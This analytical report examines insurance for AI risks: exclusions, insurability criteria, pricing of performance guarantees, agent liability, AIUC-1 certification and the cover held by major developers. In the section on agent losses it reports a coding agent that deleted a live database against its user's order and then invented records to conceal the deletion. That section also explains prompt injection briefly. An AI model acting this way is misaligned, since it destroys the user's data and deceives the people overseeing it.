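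The count also misses some of the withdrawal because it leaves out most insurers in the market for unusual risks, which don't need the same approval for their policy wording. Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow a policy through its definitions, without adding an explicit AI exclusion. Other insurers keep the cover but set a much lower limit for AI losses. Cyber policies have changed least, since many insurers treat an attack that uses AI as an ordinary cyberattack.

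CSIS also supports its account of a retreat with a chart that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of business insurance. By its count, 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. The chart is weak evidence of a retreat because it comes from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its exclusions, and because most of the combinations would be excluded even without AI. For example, employment insurance doesn't pay for patent disputes. A business needs at least one of its policies to cover each kind of loss, and the chart shows that one did for injuries, property damage, privacy breaches and biased hiring.

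### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. They put each criterion in one of three classes, the worst of which means that the risk violates insurability under traditional insurance models. They say that all the worst verdicts are on actuarial criteria, which make up the first five rows of this table:

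| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty with generative AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, chance failures look like built-in ones | Lesser problem |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once | Violation |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation can be expensive | Violation |
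| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce, but should become sufficient in the medium term | Lesser problem |
| Information | The insurer knows nearly as much as the buyer | Insurers struggle to check how a business manages its AI | Violation |
| Premium | The price covers costs and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most | Lesser problem |
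| Policy limit | Buyers find the limit high enough | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Lesser problem |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content | Lesser problem |
| Law | The cover is legal | Copyright and liability law are still changing | Lesser problem |

The Geneva Association's summary (2025) and its reissue (2026) both name maximum loss, average loss and information as the three that stand out. CSIS lists them correctly in one place but elsewhere replaces average loss with loss frequency. Jia and colleagues call their verdicts subjective and open to debate.

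The verdict on average loss is the least convincing of the three. Insurers cover airliners and oil tankers, whose losses are far from moderate, and they can limit what they pay on any policy. A limit of $1 million also fixes the maximum loss for a single customer, but the total across customers still depends on whether their losses are correlated, as they were for the 100 hospitals.

Insurers could ask customers more about their use of AI. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on this when selling policies. But cyber insurers' experience with questionnaires suggests that the answers would be of limited use. A business may also not know how much AI it uses, since employees use AI tools without telling anyone and software suppliers add AI to products the business already owns.

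Jia and colleagues also see possible adverse selection. In their survey of 600 people who help choose insurance for companies in the six largest insurance markets, businesses that used generative AI more often, or that had suffered severe failures, wanted cover more. But a company with more trucks also wants more truck insurance. Such demand harms an insurer only if it can't identify the riskier customers and charge them more, and it can ask about past failures just as it asks about past fires.

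The assessment doesn't support an exclusion as broad as Berkley's. Berkley's definition of AI includes traditional AI, which sorts data or makes predictions within a narrow task, and Jia and colleagues consider this kind relatively insurable. They also recommend that insurers start covering generative AI through pilot products instead of waiting for perfect data.

### What AI failures have cost

CSIS argues that AI losses vary too widely for anyone to calculate a typical one. Three of its examples appear often in discussions of AI insurance, and aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, gives more detail about them:

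| Case | What happened | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The airline's chatbot invented a discount for a bereaved passenger | CAD 812 | Loss: the airline had to pay |
| Arup | Employees of the engineering firm sent money to criminals after a video call with AI-generated copies of their colleagues | $25 million | Loss: stolen from the firm |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Google's AI search summary said, falsely, that a state attorney general was suing the solar company | More than $110 million | Claim: Wolf River says it lost $25 million in sales |

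One of the two actual losses is about 40,000 times the other. No court has awarded the Wolf River figure, so it shouldn't be added to these losses, especially as it is more than four times the sales the company says it lost.

Insurers can price a risk whose losses range widely in size if they know roughly how often small and large losses occur. Car insurers know this for scratched doors and for injuries that cost millions, but nobody knows it for AI. Three cases that reached the news aren't enough to estimate how often AI failures occur, since most small ones end in an apology or a refund that no one reports.

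The cases also involve different risks. CSIS describes both as failures in which a system confidently produces false content, but the AI used against Arup worked as the criminals intended. Arup could have prevented that loss by checking large payments through a separate channel, while Air Canada needed to test its chatbot. An insurer that put both in one category would learn little about either risk.

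ISO's exclusions would matter in only one of the three situations. A refund dispute like Air Canada's isn't an injury, property damage or libel, so general liability insurance probably wouldn't pay for it anyway. Theft like Arup's normally falls under crime or cyber insurance. But if an ordinary company's chatbot made up a damaging story about a competitor, Coverage B could apply to the competitor's lawsuit, and either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove that coverage.

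Insurers also point to a rise in lawsuits. The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to data from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. A cumulative total can only rise, and this one began near zero. Many of the lawsuits also concern losses that general liability insurance doesn't cover. Patent claims, for example, made up 11.9% of the lawsuits and need specialist insurance. The growth is a good reason for insurers to study AI claims, but it is a poor guide to how much a general liability insurer will have to pay.

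### The dispute over broad exclusions

Insurers exclude AI mainly because they haven't charged for the risk. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president, argues that an insurer must be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects, and that without exclusions it might refuse the customer altogether. Fenwick says insurers also worry about opaque systems and large-scale harm. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not absorb 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

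These reasons justify different exclusions. For example, an insurer might cover 10,000 businesses, each with a $1 million limit and a $5,000 premium, and so collect $50 million a year. If ordinary AI mistakes led to five claims a year of $200,000 each, the insurer could recover the $1 million total by raising each premium by $100, or 2%.

If there were also a 1-in-500 chance each year that a popular model would fail and bring a full claim from a fifth of the customers, the expected cost of that risk would be only $400 per customer. But the failure would leave the insurer owing $2 billion, or 40 years of premiums. If the insurer had to hold that much capital and investors charged 8% a year for it, the capital would cost $16,000 per customer, more than three times the present premium.

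This insurer has good reason to exclude the shared failure but little reason to exclude the ordinary mistakes. CG 40 47 excludes both because it depends on whether AI was involved, not on how many customers the failure affects. War exclusions in cyber policies had the same flaw. The insurer could instead cap the total it will pay for all claims from one model's failure. But then a customer's payment would depend on how many others had claimed, and lawyers would argue about whether two similar failures counted as one.

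Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to broad exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more uncertainty and disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Studer accepted that AI agents and autonomous decisions create some new risks, and said that brokers, insurers and clients would have to work on them together.

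Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, repeated the objection on 15 October, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He said there had been very few claims so far and that Marsh wanted to understand how the risks accumulate. Saini also reports Studer's explanation that AI mostly changes existing risks and that separating AI from the chain of causes behind any loss will become impossible.

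Studer is right about the chain of causes, and ISO's "arising out of" wording makes the difficulty worse. The small number of claims is a weaker argument. Insurers had few large terrorism claims before September 2001 and few large cyber claims before NotPetya, and in both cases they would have done better to act sooner. Marsh has its own interests, since insurance buyers pay it to find them cover, but its threat to move clients could still have an effect. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that competition might lead some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium instead of excluding it.

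The letter has not ended the trend. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Most carriers are silent on AI* that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by mid-November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked their cover. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

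### Whether missing insurance stops businesses using AI

CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because for many businesses "activities that cannot be insured are effectively prohibited". Its best example comes from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

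Businesses have so far kept adopting AI. Jia and colleagues cite surveys by the consultancy McKinsey in which the share of organisations using generative AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. Contractors are a closer test of whether the exclusions slow adoption, because 3,955 of the 4,078 filings that Trades Coverage found were for kinds of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. Trades Coverage also found no standard policy that would restore the excluded cover for contractors. Yet 38% of contractors in a 2026 industry survey reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% a year earlier.

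This evidence doesn't refute CSIS. Most of the growth happened while ordinary policies still covered AI, and many businesses may not know their cover has changed or soon will. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI. A fair test would compare businesses that know they have lost cover with similar businesses that have kept it, but nobody seems to have done this.

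There are other reasons to doubt that exclusions will work like a ban. Businesses in the survey said their main obstacles were a shortage of skilled staff, poor data and internal resistance. More than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI, but Jia and colleagues call that figure surprisingly high and advise caution. An expert at the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine told them that some firms may avoid high-risk uses of AI even when insurance is available, because they prefer to see what their competitors do first.

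The tanker example also depended on ports that refused uninsured ships. A contractor with an AI exclusion still has a general liability policy to show customers, and Gallagher notes that many public agencies assume such a policy provides the usual broad protection. If agencies and lenders began to reject policies with AI exclusions, CSIS's prediction would become much more plausible for the businesses that depend on them. The contractor would then have to find other cover or stop using AI, and it would be hard to verify that a contractor had stopped because so much ordinary software includes AI.

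Until then, the contractor is more likely to keep using AI without insurance for its mistakes. If an AI-assisted drawing leads to a collapse that injures a passer-by, the insurer can refuse to pay, and if the contractor has too few assets to pay damages, the passer-by will bear most of the loss.

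## Policies written for AI errors and AI agents

A business whose ordinary insurance excludes AI can look for a policy that expressly covers it. Specialist insurers sell two main kinds. A performance guarantee pays when an AI system makes more mistakes than its maker promised, while AI liability insurance pays when somebody claims compensation for harm the system caused. Other insurers add a clause covering AI to a cyber or professional policy, often with a low limit on AI losses.

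Munich Re has sold performance cover for AI since 2018, now under the name aiSure, and considers it suited to frequent, small losses, unlike catastrophe insurance. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the insurer Mosaic began selling aiSure cover of up to 15 million euros or dollars to AI developers in February 2026. GARP, an association of risk managers, describes two products from Armilla, one that backs a vendor's promise about performance and one that covers the liability of companies that deploy AI. The anonymous market guide AgentInsured lists Testudo among the insurers that pay third-party claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the highest limits on standalone AI policies at $50 million, citing AIUC, Armilla and Munich Re together.

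### From application to price

Suppose a bank wants to use a software company's model to estimate house prices when granting mortgages. Munich Re explains its own cover with a similar case, in which a regional bank plans to replace human valuers with AI and worries about overvaluing homes. The software company applies for a performance guarantee to pass on to the bank. The guarantee also helps the company sell its model, because doubtful customers otherwise demand long trials, according to Munich Re.

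The insurer first needs to know what the model does, how many houses it will value and who acts on the result. The parties then have to define an error, in this case an estimate at least 15% above an independent valuation. The software company guarantees an error rate of no more than 3.5%. Dennis Bertram, who runs AI underwriting at Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that there is no standard threshold. Mosaic sets one for each risk, based on the model and on what the vendor has promised its customer.

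Next, the insurer tests the model on 2,000 houses that weren't in its training data and finds 60 errors, or 3%. The bank will value 10,000 houses a year, so it should expect 300 errors. An error costs it $2,000 on average, since most borrowers repay their loans and the overvaluation then does no harm. The expected loss is $600,000 a year. The bank can budget for that sum, and if it insured it, most of the premium would only come back as claims. The policy therefore covers only errors above 350, paying $2,000 for each, up to a limit of $1 million.

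If the true error rate were exactly 3%, the yearly number of errors would have a standard deviation of about 17. The total would pass 350 in roughly one year in 600, and the insurer would expect to pay about $20 a year. But 60 errors in 2,000 houses are consistent with a true rate between about 2.3% and 3.8%. This uncertainty has a standard deviation of 38 errors a year, so the combined standard deviation is √(17² + 38²), or about 42.

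For a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the expected number of errors above the threshold is *s*[φ(*z*) − *zQ*(*z*)], where *z* is the distance from the average to the threshold in standard deviations, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and *Q*(*z*) is the probability of a result beyond it. With *s* = 42 and *z* = 1.2, the formula gives about 2.4 errors, or an expected payment of $4,700 a year. The chance of any claim is now about 12%. A test on 8,000 houses with the same error rate would cut the expected payment to about $500, so a larger test has value to the insurer even if it finds the same error rate.

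This assumes that next year's houses resemble the test houses. House valuation systems lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices fell, according to the notes to the podcast Data Science Conversations. Suppose the insurer estimates a 5% chance of a similar fall, which would double the error rate to 6% and produce 250 errors above the threshold. The insurer also needs $300,000 of capital for this policy, and investors want a 10% annual return on it.

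| Part of the premium | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in an ordinary market | 95% × $4,700 | $4,500 |
| Claims if prices fall | 5% × 250 × $2,000 | $25,000 |
| Testing and administration | | $30,000 |
| Cost of capital | 10% × $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $89,500 |

The guarantee costs about $9 per valuation. Most of the expected claims come from the estimated 5% chance of a fall, which can't be estimated by testing the model. If that chance were 10%, expected claims would almost double.

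Some guarantees pay out from the first mistake. The podcast's notes list a 100% guarantee for software that finds faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for preventing card fraud. The premium for a 100% guarantee has to cover ordinary errors as well as unexpected ones, so an insurer can offer one without believing the software is perfect.

The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* describes Mosaic's payouts as automatically triggered. Automatic payment avoids an argument over the exact loss, but someone still has to measure the errors. If the bank ordered independent valuations of only 1,000 houses, the measured rate would exceed 3.5% by chance about one time in six, even if the true rate were still 3%. The contract therefore has to specify which houses to check and how. A fixed payment can also be far too small if one overvalued house costs the bank $80,000.

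### Updates and new uses

The premium is right only for the model the insurer tested and the houses the bank described. Suppose the bank starts using the same model, unchanged, for rural homes, where its error rate is 8%. If rural homes make up 30% of valuations, the overall error rate rises to 4.5%. The bank would then have about 450 errors a year and claim $200,000, more than twice the premium.

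An update can do similar damage. If a new version raised the error rate to 4%, expected claims would be about $100,000. The insurer would need independent valuations of about 3,000 houses to be reasonably sure the rate had changed, and the bank takes more than three months to value that many. A software company that builds on another company's language model has less control over updates, because the supplier may replace the model on its own schedule.

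An insurer can protect itself by covering only the model version named in the application. This keeps the price based on the version the insurer tested, but the bank could lose cover on the day its supplier installs a security fix, so it might put off a useful update to stay insured. A better term would require notice of major changes and continue the cover for a few weeks while the insurer repeats its tests. The policy should also name the permitted uses, since using the model on rural homes would have caused a larger loss than the bad update.

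A policy might also exclude systems whose decisions the buyer can't explain. An insurer might want this because it can't easily investigate a failure that nobody understands. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that researchers disagree about the reliability of tools for examining a model's internal workings. If "explain" meant showing why a language model chose its words, the exclusion could remove almost all the cover. A buyer can more realistically promise to keep records of what the system received, what it did and which version was running.

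Insurers could also watch for changes during the policy. Model suppliers and cloud companies already know which version a customer uses, whether its content filters are on and how often its agent takes important actions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that they share this data with insurers, as some cars share driving data with car insurers. The data might show that a customer-service agent had begun to give financial advice. But the customer would have to share information about its business, and the insurer would partly depend on evidence from a supplier whose model might have caused the loss.

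### Losses through access that was properly given

The valuation model only produces a number for a person to use, but an AI agent takes actions itself. This makes it harder to predict how large a loss would be and which part of an insurance policy would apply to it.

Suppose a retailer lets an agent issue refunds of up to $200. The agent misreads a change in the returns policy and, over one weekend, pays 10,000 customers an average of $80 that the retailer didn't owe them. Every payment is within the agent's limit, but together they cost the retailer $800,000, and its insurance might not cover the loss. Its cyber policy may require a security failure and its crime policy may require theft or fraud, none of which happened. Its liability insurance won't help because customers don't sue over refunds they weren't owed.

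Existing policy wording often depends on whether someone had permission to enter a system. An agent usually has that permission but may lack permission for a particular action. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. An insurer could classify the deletion as an accident, an unauthorised act or a deliberate one, and the classification could decide whether it pays. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li says that the law treats agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners. This helps a victim find someone to sue, but it doesn't settle whether an exclusion for deliberate harm applies when the owner intended no harm.

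Attackers can also cause losses without breaking in. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them using its legitimate access. Zhu argues that insurers should therefore base the price of covering an agent mainly on the authority its owner gives it. The same model carries little risk when it drafts letters for a person to check and much more when it can send payments.

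An insurer can make limits on an agent's authority a condition of cover. If the retailer's agent could refund no more than $20,000 a day, the weekend's loss would have been $40,000 instead of $800,000. Another safeguard is the "rule of two", which gives an agent at most two of three powers: reading material from outsiders, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The retailer's agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, sees their orders and sends money. Requiring a person to approve large batches of refunds would reduce the third power, but would make those refunds slower.

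Even a policy that clearly covers agent errors must define what counts as a single loss. With a deductible of $1,000 per loss, the insurer would owe the retailer $799,000 if the weekend counted as one loss and nothing if it counted as 10,000 separate losses. The same question arose over the Twin Towers, where billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks were one event or two. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that policies specify when to treat several AI losses as one, such as when the mistakes come from the same faulty dataset.

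The parties may also blame one another. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which the deployer says the developer's agent was faulty and the developer replies that the deployer set it up badly or gave it too much access. Good records help here too, because a claims investigator could use them to reconstruct what the agent read and did, then run the same request through the underlying model alone to see whether the mistake recurs.

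That test matters because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends excluding failures that begin in the underlying model, including outages and invented facts. Three suppliers provide over 80% of such models to businesses, so one fault could bring claims from many customers at once, as in the hospital example. But invented facts are among the main risks buyers want to insure against. As with ISO's exclusions, a narrower term could exclude only the shared faults. By the report's own account, few claims will be large enough to justify a detailed investigation, which is another reason not to make ordinary cover depend on where each mistake began.

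### AIUC-1 and other standards

An insurer can't design a new test for every customer, so AIUC uses a common standard, AIUC-1. A company that wants a certificate has to pass an audit of its safeguards and procedures and reach set scores in technical tests. AIUC requires the tests every quarter and also revises the standard quarterly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares it with three alternatives:

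| Standard | Publisher | Revision | Certificate | Required test scores | Treatment of invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Every few years | Yes | No | Doesn't mention them |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards institute | Every few years | No | No | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | Yes | No | Requires a general check on outputs |
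| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Yes | Requires specific safeguards and outside tests |

The comparison favours AIUC-1 for insuring agents, although it also describes the standard as narrower and more burdensome. AIUC staff helped write the comparison. A note discloses this conflict of interest and says that three of the report's authors work for AIUC, though the author list shows four. The other authors checked the comparison for fairness but take no position on which standard is better.

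Requiring scores is better than only checking whether a company has safeguards. The report compares this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. To get the scores, testers give the system ordinary tasks and count its mistakes, which helps estimate how often losses will occur. They also attack the system to find out how much harm it could do, which helps estimate how large losses could be. Where several agents work together, testers may corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error.

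Certification also gives an insurer a reason to refuse a claim. If cover depends on a valid certificate, a company that lets it lapse may lose its insurance as well as the right to advertise the certification. Quarterly revisions help a standard keep up with new attacks, but a company could fall out of compliance without changing anything. Buyers should check how long they have to meet a new requirement, and whether missing one voids the whole policy or only excludes losses that compliance could have prevented.

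### The plan for a larger market

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most detailed plan for turning these early policies into a large market. It divides the work into eight components:

| Component | What insurers and others would do |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool records of failures and near misses in a common format |
| Correlated losses | Model events that would affect many customers at once |
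| Standards | Agree on minimum requirements that auditors can check |
| Contracts | Define AI losses, exclusions and what counts as one loss |
| Risk selection | Test systems and examine how companies manage them |
| Pricing | Combine test results with usage, safeguards and claims data |
| Monitoring | Repeat tests during the policy and help customers fix faults |
| Claims | Stop the failure, find its cause and use the findings in later policies |

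The plan's components depend on one another. For instance, an insurer can't enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model unless its standard requires customers to keep the necessary records. Under the plan, competing insurers would also share data that each might prefer to keep to itself. The rationale is that the data will go out of date within months, so keeping them secret is worth less than it was in cyber insurance. American fire insurers once used similar cooperation to set prices together, so the plan sensibly leaves prices to competition and leaves reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators to organise the rest.

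Its pricing formula multiplies the cost of an incident, its probability and the amount of AI use. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and correlated losses, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year and fails once in 50,000 tasks, and each failure costs $20,000. The expected annual loss is $400,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.3 for work in finance and 1.2 for correlated losses, and wants a 10% margin, the premium is $624,000.

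The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. If testers saw no failures in 10,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would make the expected loss $6 million. A single multiplier is also a crude way to charge for correlated losses, because the capital an insurer needs depends on which models its other customers use.

#### The 90% figure and limits in the billions

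The plan's estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover comes from a fact sheet by Aon, three of whose employees helped write the plan. The same passage quotes a warning that many insurers don't know their exposure because "they're not asking those questions and they have no data". Without those data, 90% can only be a rough estimate. It is plausible that most exposure is silent, though, since few companies have bought AI policies and most ordinary policies still don't mention AI.

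The report also says that companies could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Large companies usually get that much cover through a tower, in which several insurers each cover one layer of the loss. Twenty insurers offering $50 million each could provide $1 billion. Insurers already assemble towers of that size for property, so the target is conceivable. But AI limits would have to grow at least twentyfold in about four years. American nuclear insurers have a far longer record than AI insurers and still offer only $500 million per site.

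The plan's 37 authors include academics, policy researchers, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and people from insurers and brokers. They bring a wide range of expertise, although being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim. Many also work for companies that would sell, arrange or need the insurance. AIUC has the most direct interest because it sells both certificates and policies.

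That interest matters when judging AIUC's estimate that about $200 billion of American output over a decade depends on what insurers do. AIUC started with an International Monetary Fund forecast of what AI will add to the economy, then assumed that insurance could move the country's AI readiness score, currently 0.77, to as low as 0.71 or as high as 0.79. Most of the $200 billion follows from those two chosen scores, and the calculation includes no evidence that insurance would change readiness by that much.

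### Whether testing predicts claims

A test can show that one version of a system makes fewer mistakes than another on a given set of tasks. An insurer also needs to know whether systems with better scores produce fewer or smaller claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doesn't claim that this has been established yet. It says that insurers will learn from the first years of auditing which safeguards reduce losses and which tests predict them best.

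AIUC's analysis of public data gives some reason for optimism about the technology. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC warns that the data are noisy and cover a short period. The data also include only reported incidents and don't compare tested systems with untested ones.

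The report finds further support in cyber insurance. Over eight years, the quarter of large American cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, far below the market. The report attributes this at least partly to their careful choice of customers and their safety advice. But the analyst selected these insurers for their low loss ratios, so they would look good even if they had only been lucky. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied only through luck, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best five would still average about 24 points below the mean and the worst five about 24 points above it. That gap of 48 points is close to the 53 that the report found in 2019. Real differences in skill probably exist too, but showing them would require following the same insurers from year to year.

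A German survey comes closer to the right comparison. Over four years, cyber losses grew by about 70% among insured companies and 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer, but the difference could equally mean that careful companies were more likely to buy insurance.

Direct research on agents is only beginning. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) analyses traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. On 1,000 traces from software tasks, controls based on these records reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Experts checked the labels on 300 traces and accepted 295 without changes, so the labels seem reliable. These results suggest that an insurer could learn a lot from an agent's records, but Xu calculated the losses from the traces, not from claims that an insurer paid.

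Anaesthesia offers a better example of learning from claims. American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled records of closed malpractice cases to find out what had gone wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training would also have helped, so the project doesn't account for the whole improvement. The project also had two decades to learn about a human body that didn't change, while an AI insurer may have only months before the next model makes some of its lessons obsolete.

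Nobody seems to have published a comparison of claims from certified and uncertified AI systems, and AIUC-1 has existed only since 2025. If 5% of uncertified systems produced a claim each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 900 systems of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Researchers would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification. An insurer could do this by offering free testing to a random half of its new customers and comparing the two groups' claims.

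## What cover the largest AI developers have

A $50 million policy limit is large for most software vendors but tiny for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many of those vendors build on. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with help from the broker Aon. According to Insurance Journal, one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses.

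No newer figure seems to be public, and CSIS was still using $300 million in 2026. OpenAI filed for a stock market listing that June, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In November, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that OpenAI didn't plan to go public until the following year.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and have the cash to pay for it. He said such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Kevin Kalinich of Aon also thinks insurers lack the capacity to cover model providers, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*.

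### Claims against the developers

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. OpenAI's reported cover is a fifth of that amount. CSIS says the money is coming from Anthropic's balance sheet. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports only that insurance didn't cover the full settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it. EconoFact says it is unclear how much Anthropic is paying directly.

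The settlement shows how large a claim can be, but it is little evidence of whether insurers could cover an AI accident. The authors sued over how Anthropic had obtained their books, which was a business decision and not a failure of its models. Insurers are wary of covering deliberate acts, whether or not AI is involved.

Other claims are still pending. The New York Times and a group of authors are suing OpenAI over copyright, and damages could reach billions of dollars. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT are also suing the company, and a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation in June 2026. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so it could pay far more than its insurance would.

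Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers stand to gain from a high estimate, and a potential liability is not a forecast of what courts will award. But AI developers may be easier to sue than earlier internet companies. Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It may give less protection to a company whose own model helped write the harmful text.

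### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks publicly before it listed its shares in November 2026. It warns in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", would have enough capacity or expertise to insure it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes this passage, which is the filing's main one on insurance.

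Capacity here means capital. American property and casualty insurers have roughly $1 trillion of it, but that money must also cover claims on every house, car and factory they insure, so they could risk only a small part of it on one AI company. Expertise means knowing what to charge and which precautions to require. More capital wouldn't help an insurer that couldn't estimate the risk at all. Anthropic also says, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

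Companies have a legal reason to write such warnings because shareholders can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out. The passage is therefore not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or what it would cost, but it is consistent with what brokers and insurers have said about their own limits. Neither CBS News nor the National Law Review reports how much insurance Anthropic has.

### Self-insurance and captives

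Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that both companies were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had discussed self-insurance, which means setting money aside for claims, and creating a captive, an insurer that it would own. It said at the time that it had no captive. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* to lead its evaluation of captives.

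In its simplest form, self-insurance is a reserve in the company's accounts, which managers can later spend on something else. A captive is a separate company with its own licence and capital. The parent pays it a premium, and the captive pays the parent's claims. Suppose a developer pays its captive $200 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and a $1 billion claim arrives after two years. The captive has collected only $400 million, so the parent must provide most of the other $600 million unless it gave the captive a lot of capital at the start. The group loses $1 billion with or without the captive.

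A captive can still be useful, because its owner can't easily divert its money to buying computer chips and it can buy reinsurance directly. But the owner decides what premium to charge itself and which precautions to require. If the captive's managers thought a new model was too dangerous to cover, the executives who wanted to release it could overrule them. The regulator that licenses the captive checks its finances, not the safety of its owner's AI. Outsiders have money at stake only for the part of the risk, if any, that a reinsurer takes on.

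Developers seem to value an outsider's judgment. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell special policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that somebody else has examined the risk and accepted some of it. A $50 million policy would equal about 0.04% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September 2026, so Anthropic wouldn't need it for the money. However, an insurer that can lose only $50 million has little reason to look for what could cause a $50 billion failure.

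### Limits in customers' contracts

Developers can also reduce their losses through their contracts. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and rule out claims for lost profits. If a clinic paid $300,000 a year for an AI agent that deleted its patient records, and restoring them cost $5 million, the developer would owe the clinic at most $300,000 under such a contract. If the clinic's own insurer had excluded AI, the clinic would have to pay the other $4.7 million itself. CSIS says these caps push the remaining risk onto deployers and, through them, onto consumers.

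AI suppliers often make an exception for intellectual property. If an author sues the clinic because a leaflet the model wrote copied her book, the developer will defend the case and pay any damages, often without a cap. This makes sense because the developer chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. The promise usually has conditions, such as that the customer didn't try to copy the book. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover someone else's losses. Large customers negotiate their own terms and rarely publish them, so outsiders can't add up what developers have promised.

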